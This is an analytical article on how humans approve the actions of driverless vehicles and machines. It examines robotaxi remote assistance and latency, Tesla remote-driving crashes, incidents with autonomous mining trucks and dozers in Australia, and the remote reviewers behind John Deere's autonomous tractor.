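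Markey asked the companies to report every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none, but it typically runs its cars with a person on board, so its record is weak evidence about driverless operation. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, citing confidential business information, and Zoox referred him to its public crash reports. Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

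Waymo's letter also describes a tool that seems to conflict with its statement that none of its staff can drive a car remotely. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. Whether this counts as remote driving depends on how far the software can still reject the prompt, which the letter doesn't explain.

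### Latency and response time

Latency is only a small part of the time between a request and its answer. That response time also includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent takes to look and decide. Waymo's median latency is a fraction of a second, while its average response time is "a matter of seconds".

Suppose the van behind the parked lorry asks an agent abroad to approve crossing into the oncoming lane. She sees the lane with a delay of 250 milliseconds (ms) and takes six seconds to approve, and her advice takes another 250 ms to arrive. By then, a car coming the other way at 30 mph has covered about 87 metres since the camera took the picture. Latency accounts for less than 7 of those metres, and moving the agent to a US centre, with 150 ms each way, would save less than 3. The car covers the other 80 or so while the agent decides, and only the van's own check as it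 pulls out can allow for that movement.

Waymo says its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, and no company in the table describes using advice that way. Markey's office appears to assume that agents help vehicles out of sudden danger, where "every second — or millisecond — counts", but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. It also asks whether a slow connection contributed to the school bus error. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so the longer overseas link was not involved.

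Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about distance. Waymo says distance matters much less than the network, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds around 8 ms, which nobody would notice. Axios reports in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* that some of the agents are 8,500 miles away in the Philippines. That distance adds at least 68 ms, most of the 100 ms gap, though a 100 ms delay hardly matters when agents are giving advice.

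Remote driving is different because the delay affects the person's own corrections. She sees the car drift towards a kerb after a delay, and her steering takes effect later still. The table shows how far a vehicle travels during various total delays, excluding her reaction time.

| Speed | 150 ms | 300 ms | 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 mph | 0.7 m | 1.3 m | 3.1 m |
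| 30 mph | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 9.4 m |
| 65 mph | 4.4 m | 8.7 m | 20.3 m |

During the delay, a vehicle moves centimetres at walking pace but more than the length of a car on a freeway, which is a good reason for the low speed limits on remote driving. Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers at all because remote driving is sensitive to latency.

### The 300-millisecond figure

Markey's office states that a latency of "only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous". Its source is a simulator experiment with 28 participants by Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*. They tested delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms on tasks such as parking, a double curve and a course marked with pylons. A delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair driving. At 300 ms, performance was clearly worse in the complex tasks, especially the pylon course, but the delay was often tolerable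 in simple or slow ones. Varying the delay during the drive did not consistently worsen performance.

So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the senator's. It measured how well people drove in a simulator, where nobody was in danger, and found that performance on the harder tasks began to suffer at a delay of between 150 and 300 ms. In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, a conference talk, Neumeier (2019) described 300 ms as tolerable based on a user study, but set the requirement at 250 ms to be safe. He also measured mobile networks over about 5,200 kilometres of driving and found that remote driving looked possible, but that the connection varied too much to rely on at all times.

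A newer experiment makes the threshold look even less firm. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people remotely drove a simulated car past scenes of the kind that stop an automated one, including a faulty railway crossing and a construction site. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and compressed the video by varying amounts. Their equipment already had a delay of about 413 ms, so the total was roughly 500 to 700 ms. Performance suffered only modestly, but both delay and poor video made the work more demanding. Driving speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case with 300 ms added and moderately compressed video, but the tests could not show this for heavily compressed video.

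A driver who keeps up her speed as the delay grows travels further before each correction takes effect, so that finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The two experiments are also hard to compare, because one added its delays to a much slower system than the other appears to have had.

The 413 ms is also relevant to the companies' figures. Waymo defines latency as the time to transmit information, which may be the smaller part of the delay a remote driver experiences, because cameras, video compression and screens add to it. A remote driver also depends on transmission in both directions. Motional's figures add up to 380 ms for the round trip, which is one reason it is good that its agents only advise.

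### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla told Markey that its operators may take direct control of a robotaxi as "the final escalation maneuver", once everything else has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, although another answer in the same letter requires the car to be stationary. The ADS checks the connection quality and the car's condition before granting access, then limits the operator to 10 mph. Tesla says direct control lets operators move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or Tesla employee to reach it.

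By the autumn of 2026, remote operators had been in control during five Tesla robotaxi crashes, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays the news site Electrek's analysis of federal crash reports. In Austin in July 2025, a car would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for help. The operator accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator who had taken over to help with navigation hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

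The other three came later in 2026. A car struck a tree stump in Houston in May. In August, an operator in Dallas tried to pass between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph, and another operator in Austin hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, still counted five in November.

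The cap seems to have kept the crashes minor, since the known speeds were all below it, but it did not prevent them. Latency could have contributed to the first two, since a car at 8 mph covers about a metre in 300 ms. It can hardly explain the Dallas crash, where the car would have moved about 5 centimetres in that time. The more likely problem there was judging a narrow gap from camera images, which a faster connection would not have fixed.

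It is hard to say whether five is a lot, because Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over. They were driving in about one in seven of the 36 robotaxi incidents Tesla had reported, but they take over only where the software is already stuck, and any driver would be more likely to scrape something there. The crashes do show that a remote driver can introduce an error when the car is stationary and, for the moment, safe.

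The first two crashes had already happened when Tesla wrote to Markey on March 26, 2026. They became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the narratives in its crash reports. That is the clearest change in company practice since the letters.

### When advice is not enough

If a vehicle stays stuck, the company may have to send staff, but in an emergency the nearest person is often a police officer.

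This happened in Austin early on Sunday, March 1, 2026, after a gunman opened fire in the nightlife district on West 6th Street, killing three people and injuring 15 others, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A passenger had summoned a Waymo to the area. Waymo said the car found the road blocked, began a U-turn, met emergency vehicles and briefly yielded to them, according to a Fox News report cited by CarPro. A bystander's video shows the car stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it and people shouting at it to move.

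Axios pieced together the timing from the video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he could get into the front seat. He then took nearly a minute, while still talking to Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had already looked for another route, and local officials said the delay did not significantly hinder the response.

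Most of that time was spent getting a person into the driver's seat. Since the car was stationary, a Tesla operator might have been able to drive it out of the way remotely, and this is the best argument for allowing remote control. Clearing an ambulance's path would be worth scratching an SUV. But the argument applies only to emergencies, and at least one of the Tesla crashes began with an ordinary request for help with navigation.

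The Austin Chronicle reports that, minutes later that night, firefighters found four or five more Waymos stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances queued behind them. Firefighters and police tried to direct the cars with hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. Remote assistance got the cars moving once the crews contacted it. A system that waits for the vehicle to ask for help can be slow to notice that the vehicle is in someone's way, because the car may have stopped exactly as it was programmed to.

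A remote agent who hears from people at the scene also has to decide whom to believe. In June 2026, after a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). That summary, which is machine-generated and should be read with some caution, attributes part of the delay to a remote dispatcher who asked for an officer's identification. Without such a check, anyone could claim to be an officer and get access to the car. The check would take less time if emergency crews had a way to prove their identity set up in advance, such as a code their control room already held.

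Waymo operated in six US cities in February 2026. By August it was sending cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Police and fire crews in each new city have to learn how to reach Waymo's remote staff. Austin's ambulance service told Axios that its responders already train for stopped driverless vehicles, but the crews at Sixth and Guadalupe began with hand signals.

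## How do driverless mines use human approval?

A mining company can avoid most encounters like the one between the Waymos and the firefighters in Austin because it owns the roads and decides who drives on them. It can train every driver in how the machines behave and fit every vehicle with equipment that reports its position to a central computer. People in a driverless mine still approve things, but often they are approving a route, a map or a restart rather than responding to a prompt from a truck, and they don't always realise they are doing it.

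There were 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025.

### How a haulage system works

An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless trucks, the central software that directs them, and a control room. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, describes how satellite positioning locates each truck while laser scanners, radar and cameras detect obstacles. The software chooses routes, manages traffic and dispatches trucks, and a private radio network connects the system.

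The trucks drive in lanes in a virtual model of the mine, which a worker called a builder updates as the pit changes shape. The system projects a "permission line" along the stretch of lane that a truck is about to use, and drivers of manned vehicles can see these lines on a screen in the cab. If a manned vehicle strays across the line, the truck brakes. The system also projects a virtual safety bubble around each manned vehicle, and a truck stops when the bubble overlaps its lane. A truck also stops if it loses its radio signal.

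Rio Tinto told Australia's Mining Monthly that its driverless trucks in Western Australia, mostly Komatsus, stop automatically if they detect a passenger vehicle approaching (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*). Fortescue, another iron ore company, helped develop Caterpillar's MineStar system and admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained staff to its autonomous zones. Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), advises mines to keep driverless and manned machines apart where possible. Excavators are the usual exception, because people still operate them and the trucks have to pull up alongside.

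Some mines also let staff stop the machines. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes a portable device that workers at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales now carry. It stops every driverless dozer within 400 metres, and a worker may use it for any reason. The person using this override has a better view of the danger than anyone in the control room.

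### What stops a machine and what releases it

A mine can stop its trucks easily, since a halted truck on a private road usually endangers nobody. The table shows several ways a truck or dozer can stop, and what it takes to get it moving again. The last three rows describe the Wilpinjong dozers, which use a Caterpillar system.

| What halts the machine | What lets it move again | Does a person approve the restart? |
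|---|---|---|
| A truck detects an object in its lane | A worker clears the object | Yes |
| A manned vehicle's safety bubble overlaps a truck's lane | The bubble disappears | No |
| A truck loses its signal | The signal returns | Not always |
| A dozer fails to move as expected | The operator selects it and restarts its work | Yes |
| A dozer makes 12 passes without any input from its operator | The operator reconnects to it | Yes |
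| A dozer comes within 20 metres of a manned excavator | The operator overrides the stop for 30 seconds | Yes |

The first row describes the mine approval most like a robotaxi's request. Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a mine in Western Australia for *From truck driver to systems engineer* and found that clearing detected objects was one of the jobs automation had left to people. Suppose a truck stops on a ramp for something the size of a football. The object might be a fallen rock that could ruin a tyre, or a harmless clod of earth, in which case the truck has made a false stop.

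A controller deciding whether to clear a stop may have little information. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that people in control rooms have no direct information about the state of the road and depend on staff in the pit to describe it. Companies are also moving control rooms from mines to distant cities, which makes it harder for controllers to know the road's condition. A sensible rule would let the controller clear the stop remotely if a camera or a nearby driver can show what the object is, and otherwise require someone to go and look. Regulators seem to leave the details to each mine. In *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), DMIRS, then Western Australia's mining regulator, told mines to assess the risks wherever staff may override a safety control, but did not specify what a controller must see before clearing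 a stop.

Mines have good reason to be strict about human approval. When a truck fails to complete a dump, a controller can remotely order it to tip its load, but is supposed to check the signal lights at the dump first. Research quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that automation had not stopped trucks tipping when the light was red. The trucks had passed the decision to a controller, who presumably had not checked the light.

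### A junction that existed only in the software

In August 2014, a driverless truck hit a manned water cart, a tanker that sprays the roads, on the night shift at an open pit in Western Australia. *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, the account by the regulator WorkSafe WA, traces the chain of causes from the start.

1. Somebody released a new junction and turnaround loop for use in the control system.
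2. Nobody marked the junction on the ground or told drivers what it was for.
3. The controller directed a truck to turn right there and loop round to an excavator.
4. The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but was not fully aware of where the truck was going.
5. The truck detected the cart in its path too late to stop from about 40 km/h. The cart's driver swerved or braked too late as well, and suffered minor injuries.

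The truck was covering about 11 metres every second. The controller had approved a route that was valid in the software, so there was nothing to make the truck request approval again. A request would probably not have helped, because the controller's display showed the same junction as the truck's map. Only the cart's driver could have noticed that the actual road had no junction, but an unmarked junction looks like ordinary road, so the driver had no warning. WorkSafe WA also blamed the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system. A second person could have checked the changes at step 1, hours earlier.

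Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 public summaries of incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. The most common type was a manned vehicle straying into a truck's permission line, which happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision. Several of the drivers had been looking at their screens. One misread a truck's position on the map at night, with a light tower shining into his windscreen. Another was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when he saw its headlights turn towards him. A third lost track of his surroundings while studying a screen mounted between the front seats.

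Drivers may also come to rely on the trucks to stop. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres in front of a truck that had already braked for it. The light vehicle's driver, who could have been killed if the road had been wet, neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that he trusted the truck to give way and went first on purpose.

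Other errors happened because people entered the wrong information into the system or forgot to enter it. Drivers of light vehicles have to lock an area electronically while people are working in it, and trucks drove into areas that drivers had forgotten to lock. In May 2018, staff moved the virtual boundary of a driverless drill to the wrong place, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. It stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill only because workers saw it and called the control room.

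These summaries can't show how often such incidents happen. They leave out encroachments that ended safely and went unreported, so seven collisions in 18 cases is not a collision rate. They also end in 2021, and the number of trucks has grown considerably since then. They are still better than what most countries offer. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, looked for detailed incident descriptions internationally and found them only in Australia.

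### Trucks that restarted unexpectedly

The DMIRS rule on overriding safety controls followed a near miss in December 2019. A trailer that provided radio coverage failed, two trucks stopped, and the mine sent two workers to recover them by hand. Staff believed every truck nearby had lost its signal and could not move, and they gave instructions to deactivate the manned vehicles in the area, which had lost their signal.

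In fact, the two trucks still had a signal. They had stopped because nearby manned vehicles had dropped off the network, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles kept the trucks from moving. When somebody deactivated the last vehicle, its bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded the horn twice and drove forward, just as the workers were about to climb aboard. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way and the truck drove past.

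Whoever deactivated that vehicle had, in effect, approved the restart of two trucks without knowing it. No screen prompted them to confirm that the area was clear. The trucks were in "exception mode", in which the brakes are on but the truck can drive off by itself once the cause of the stop has gone. Staff are supposed to approach a truck only after it has been put into suspended mode. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers did not notice them. DMIRS thought that earlier network faults might have made the workers less alert to the danger. The trucks also could not detect a person about to board. DMIRS also recommended more reliable networks and moving stranded trucks by remote control.

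The same thing has happened elsewhere when a signal returned. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator lowered his bucket and left his cab during a communications failure. As he was returning, the signal came back and a Caterpillar truck that was already in position began reversing towards the excavator. The truck hit the excavator's arm before he could move it away, but he was unhurt, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked truck after its Wi-Fi connection returned. Press reports say that the moving truck's laser scanner had detected the parked truck and at first kept the moving truck stationary. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that something clearly did fail.

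The safe stop worked in all of these cases. The danger came when a machine resumed an old command after its surroundings had changed while it was waiting. Requiring a controller to approve each restart would help if the controller first confirmed where everyone was. The Queensland inspectorate took a similar view and told mines to review their start-up procedures after outages. But if the network dropped out several times a shift, the controller would have to approve many restarts, nearly all of them safe, and after 200 of these might not check the next one carefully.

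Restarting a truck by hand can also be dangerous. In October 2018, a worker climbed into a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of another truck that was passing in a single lane. Although every component was working as designed, the first truck was not yet broadcasting its position properly, and nothing in the cab showed this.

### The excavator in slot 16

At the Wilpinjong mine, one person supervises several dozers that never request human approval when there is a hazard ahead. The dozers push rock and soil off the coal in parallel strips called slots. From a trailer at the mine, the operator drives the dozer remotely for the first push in each slot, and the dozer then repeats the push by itself. The 12-pass limit in the table forces the operator to reconnect, but if something moves into the slot after the second pass, the dozer could make up to 10 more passes before then.

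On May 27, 2019, a trainee was controlling three dozers under an experienced operator's supervision. A manned excavator was working along the rock face behind the slots. Its driver had discussed the afternoon's work with them after lunch, but nobody mentioned where each dozer was. He believed all three had moved to the southern end during his break, although one was still in slot 16, near the middle.

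A bank of earth should have separated the excavator operator from the dozers. He worked along behind it until it ended next to slot 16, then moved into the slot, facing away from it. Heaped earth had blocked his view of the dozer. At about 1.40 pm the dozer reversed into the back of his excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways into the rock face. The dozer was still heading for its programmed position, so it kept reversing and hit the excavator several more times. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, after its tracks had slipped for five seconds and the software registered a fault.

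The trainee had been watching a second dozer, then switched to the third, which had stopped pushing, to look for the fault. His main screen showed four camera views from whichever dozer he had selected, and a narrow side panel showed two small views from each of the others. The excavator did not appear on the position display because it had no Caterpillar equipment and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system. An overhead camera that might have shown the whole area had not been reset after an earlier move, and its picture shared a screen with another system.

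The NSW Resources Regulator concluded that the operator could not see where the excavator was. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say the side panel did contain this information, but in a form that was easy to miss. Both can be right, since a thumbnail of a reversing dozer's rear view is of little use to someone busy with another machine. They add that people are bad at this kind of watching, which has been studied extensively. The trainee was attending to the dozer that had reported a problem, as the system had prompted him to, and so was less able to notice the one that hadn't.

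The excavator driver was best placed to intervene but had no way to do so. After the first impact he tried to radio the control trailer, but the channel was busy. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped.

Before the collision, the mine had considered automatic collision avoidance in its risk assessment but decided it was not reasonably practicable. Afterwards the mine installed it. The excavator and dozers now track each other, with an alert at 25 metres and an automatic stop at 20. The mine also gave the overhead camera its own screen, and workers in the area must carry the portable stop device. The mine no longer needs the earth banks. I think this is a clear improvement on a person watching a side panel, but the protection now depends on the tracking equipment, which wasn't working on the day of the collision.

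### The Jimblebar figure

The best-known evidence for driverless haulage comes from BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the rate of haul truck incidents there fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. The figure covers manned and driverless trucks together, so it is not a comparison of the two.

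Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours of driving, and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer.

A steep fall in the driverless trucks' rate over time is compatible with a small gap between driverless and manned trucks if the rate for manned trucks was falling too. Suppose the driverless trucks' rate in five successive years was 2,400, 1,200, 450, 180 and 100. In this invented example, the last figure is 96% below the first, but the five-year average is still 866. The mine only opened in 2013, and some of the improvement may have come from a new workforce settling in. There was no similar mine without driverless trucks to compare it with, so it is hard to say how much of the 90% fall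 automation caused.

Counting incidents also misses the most obvious benefit, which is that nobody is in either cab when two driverless trucks collide. Lightning once struck a driverless truck and blew up a tyre, which wrecked part of the cab but hurt no one. By Rio Tinto's own count, its driverless sites have had about a tenth as many near-collisions as its manned ones. I find it plausible that driverless haulage is considerably safer, but the 90% figure is a poor measure of the difference.

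Pascoe and colleagues concluded that automation had changed the mine's risks more than it had removed them. The most common hazard with manned trucks was the driver's awareness, and with driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. Ten of the 53 Western Australian summaries describe trucks losing their grip on wet roads. In July 2017, an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slid on a surface that a water cart had probably overwatered. Within nine seconds, it braked, left its lane, braked harder and slid into the roadside bank. Engineers found that it had operated as designed, but braking hard mid-slide may have made the slide worse. Another truck spun 90 degrees and rolled onto its side.

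No controller could have approved or vetoed anything in nine seconds. Someone could have helped earlier by slowing the trucks because the ramp was wet. A driver would have felt the surface through the wheel, but a controller only learns about it if someone in the pit calls in.

### Work in the control room

All of these safeguards depend on the controller having time to check, and field evidence suggests that controllers have little. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four Australian coal and iron ore companies over six years, interviewed more than 100 people and worked as a controller for five months. Of the 232 tasks involved in running a fleet, controllers had some part in 122 and direct responsibility for 52, while the next busiest role had 17.

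In driverless operations, controllers had to act every few minutes, often on several things at once. They answered radio calls, responded to alarms, updated data and wrote reports by hand on events that the system had already recorded. Some went six hours without a break, and Chirgwin saw several fall asleep at their desks. Controllers who had worked with both kinds of fleet told her that they had expected automation to make the job easier, but it had made it harder. The driverless control rooms had more staff, including the builders, but either the software or the control room now had to make every decision that drivers used to make in the cab.

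Chirgwin had helped a manufacturer install one of the systems, and most of her interviews were informal. This closeness to the work is both a strength and a weakness of her study. She recorded tasks and working conditions, which do not directly show how often controllers made wrong decisions. Still, controllers who have no time to use the toilet are unlikely to study a camera picture for long before clearing a stop.

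The number of machines per controller varies with the work. One controller, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues from Todd Pascoe's doctoral research, looked after about 25 trucks with the help of one builder and described the job as "relentless". Unlike the trucks, the driverless loaders at Northparkes, an underground copper and gold mine in New South Wales, need an operator to drive them remotely during loading in every cycle. They then travel and dump by themselves. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) reports that one person could run four loaders, but crews found this too tiring and settled on three.

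The system at Northparkes also raised alarms for many faults that mattered only to engineers, and operators had to acknowledge each one. They grew so used to doing this that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error. The mine cut the number of alarms. Acknowledging an alarm is a small act of approval, and the same habit would make routine restart approvals dangerous.

*Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, the most recent study of this kind, also concerns underground loaders. Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas wrote it for the World Mining Congress in Lima in June 2026. They interviewed ten people at one mine, five of them control room operators, and watched the work for three days. The mine had begun automating in 2022. Some operators ran one loader and others up to three. Their alerts were all visual, and they differed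 on which conditions called for action. Handovers between shifts were short and inconsistent.

Operators disagreed about the workload. One found it much the same as driving a loader, another found it harder to concentrate after long periods of monitoring, and a third thought conditions underground had put more pressure on manual drivers. The Wi-Fi dropped out so often during the three days that operators could not run the loaders consistently. Several felt cut off from the crews underground, who worked different shifts. Controllers depend on people in the pit to tell them what their screens don't show, but at this mine the two groups rarely spoke unless a task required it. Ten interviews at a single mine are too few to tell how common these experiences are.

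## Who decides when a driverless tractor stops?

A farmer with a driverless tractor usually knows the field better than anyone, whereas the loader controllers at the underground mine relied on crews they rarely spoke to. But the farmer left the cab to do something else, and every request for a decision interrupts him. John Deere, the American machinery maker, has described in some detail how it spares him most of these interruptions. Its driverless tractor pulls tillage tools, which break up and turn the soil, and remote reviewers look at many of its stops before anyone contacts the farmer.

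### What makes the tractor stop

The farmer drives the tractor to the field, sets up the job and climbs out. Kramer (2026), in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviewed Tyler Zima, who looks after tillage and autonomy at the Deere dealer RDO Equipment. Zima says the phone app offers to start the tractor once the farmer is about 150 feet away. The farmer swipes to confirm, and the tractor sounds its horn, flashes its lights and sets off.

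The first version, announced in January 2022 (John Deere, 2022), has six pairs of stereo cameras. The two cameras in each pair record slightly different images, and the software uses the difference to calculate how far away an object is. A neural network assigns every pixel to a category. In Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), Gaurav Bansal of Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that develops the system, listed five categories: ground, sky, trees, large objects such as animals and rocks, and the tool behind the tractor. The tractor stops if the network detects an unknown object within about 10 metres.

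Deere says that the network classifies each pixel in about 100 milliseconds, but the first version processed only three pictures a second. If an object appeared just after one picture, the next would come a third of a second later, so up to 430 milliseconds could pass before the software requested a stop. At 8.5 mph, roughly the top speed of that version, the tractor would travel 1.6 metres in that time, leaving more than 8 metres for braking.

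After the tractor halts, its software examines the surroundings again. Deere's Joe Liefer said that the tractor restarts automatically if it finds no problem (Jensen, *John Deere Unveils Fully Autonomous Tractor*, early 2022). Zima likewise said in January 2026 that the tractor stops when dust covers about 70% of the cameras' view and restarts when the air clears.

This is close to what happened at the Western Australian mine where two trucks drove off once the safety bubbles around nearby vehicles had disappeared. The tractor has an advantage over those trucks because its cameras check for people on all sides before it moves. But Zima mentions the horn and lights only for the first start. If the tractor doesn't repeat them after a dust stop, someone who has walked up to it might get no warning that it is about to move.

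### SparkAI and the reviewers

If the object is still there after the tractor stops, the tractor sends pictures to remote reviewers. Bansal said in May 2022 that several reviewers look at the pictures independently. If they all agree that it was a false stop, they restart the tractor. The process takes about 23 seconds.

Requiring all the reviewers to agree is cautious, but it leaves some harmless stops unresolved. Suppose there are three reviewers whose errors are independent. If each recognises a harmless shadow 95% of the time, all three will agree on about 86% of shadows, so roughly one harmless stop in seven stays unresolved. If each wrongly dismisses one real obstacle in 20, all three will dismiss the same obstacle only once in 8,000 cases. The true rate of missed obstacles is probably much higher, because even reviewers who don't consult each other look at the same pictures, and a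 rock that is hard to see in the dust is hard for all of them. Reviewers may also get worse at spotting real obstacles if nearly everything they see is harmless.

The reviewers came from SparkAI, a New York company founded in 2020. Deere had been its customer for a few years when it bought the company in March 2023. Crowe (2023), in *John Deere acquires SparkAI's human-in-the-loop tech*, describes the process:

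1. When the tractor's software has low confidence, it sends SparkAI pictures and other data.
2. Several "mission specialists", whom SparkAI has trained for this kind of work, judge what the pictures show.
3. SparkAI's software combines their judgments with its own results and returns an answer.
4. The tractor's software combines the answer with what it already knows and chooses an action.

The specialists' official role was to supply a fact, such as whether a dark line ahead was a ditch or a shadow, and they did not steer. But the tractor moved when they answered "shadow", so their answers worked as approvals, much as the remote agent's "No" did for the Waymo at the school bus.

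SparkAI said that this happened thousands of times a day. Deere had fewer than 50 autonomous tractors on farms at the time, according to Miller's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (April 2023). Even 2,000 requests a day would average more than 40 per tractor, so it seems more likely that the figure covered all of SparkAI's customers than that Deere's tractors were getting stuck that often.

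Deere gave two reasons for the purchase. Liefer told Miller that SparkAI could clear a false stop and restart the tractor without notifying the farmer, who would get a report at the end of the job. Willy Pell, then a vice president at Blue River, said the purchase would let Deere ship products sooner. He also expected the reviewers' answers to become training data that Deere could later use to automate some of their work.

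Deere has also cut false stops by changing what the software ignores. Its tractors kept stopping for birds, so Deere added a category called "floaters" and programmed the tractors to keep driving when they detect one, since birds fly away. This saves time for both reviewers and farmers. But if the software mistakes a solid object for a floater, the tractor will drive at it without sending a reviewer a picture.

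### What the farmer approves

When the reviewers conclude that an obstacle is real, the farmer gets a phone notification with a picture. He can send the tractor round the object, which leaves a patch of ground untilled, or go out and move it. Bansal called this choice a business decision. In August 2022, Liefer said in Mobility Engineering's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy* that the farmer gives "permission to route around an object" and can clean up the field later. Michael Porter, a Deere marketing manager, described the same choice to AgriNews (2025) at a farm show.

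This is approval in the strict sense, and it is easier than most approvals on roads because the tractor is stationary, the object is usually something like a rock that won't move, and no other traffic is coming. The farmer mainly has to choose between leaving a strip of soil unworked and driving to the field.

Zima's account from January 2026 gives a third category, in which no remote approval is possible.

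| Why the tractor stopped | What happens next | Who lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | It waits until the cameras can see | Nobody |
| An object it cannot drive over | It sends five pictures to Blue River | Blue River's reviewers, the farmer by phone, or both |
| A person or vehicle | It leaves autonomous mode | Someone who has come back to the field |

The rule for people and vehicles makes sense even if the picture is clear, because they may move before anyone answers, whereas a rock won't. A child in the photograph may have walked behind the plough by then.

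The interview is less clear about who approves the detour in the middle row. Zima says Blue River gives "the go ahead on what the next step is", either a route around the object or a call for someone to go to the tractor. Kramer then sums up by saying the farmer has to tell the tractor what to do on his phone, and Zima does not correct him. Perhaps reviewers decide that a detour is possible and the farmer then approves it, which would match what Deere described in 2022 and 2023.

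### Reviewers on the second-generation system

Deere showed its second-generation system in January 2025 and released it as an upgrade kit that February (John Deere, 2025). The system has 16 cameras on the cab roof, a visual range of 25 metres or more and a top working speed of 12 mph, 40% faster than before, according to Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025*.

Deere's descriptions of this system suggest that the reviewers are gone. Jahmy Hindman, its chief technology officer, told journalists before the January 2025 launch that it was a full autonomous solution, not one "augmented" with a teleoperator. He described the human involved as the customer with a phone. On its undated product page, Deere promises the farmer an alert when the tractor senses an obstacle and does not mention reviewers. A Deere manager gave a similar account in TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, saying that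 the operator receives a notification and can respond remotely.

A year after Hindman, Zima said that Blue River was "on the backside right now monitoring these machines". He has supported these tractors for four tillage seasons, so he is likely to know. Hindman's remark about teleoperators may also be true, since a reviewer who looks at five pictures is not driving. But Hindman also said that the machine does its job "without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with Zima's account. Deere probably still had both layers in January 2026, with the reviewers now working at its subsidiary. Zima did not say how many reviewers look at each stop, whether they must all agree, or how long they take.

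A farmer has good reason to ask who decides. If reviewers clear a stop before he hears of it, someone he has never met is restarting a tractor of around 18 tonnes on his land. The farmer is still the person most likely to know whether someone is nearby, such as his daughter walking the dog.

### The cost of false stops

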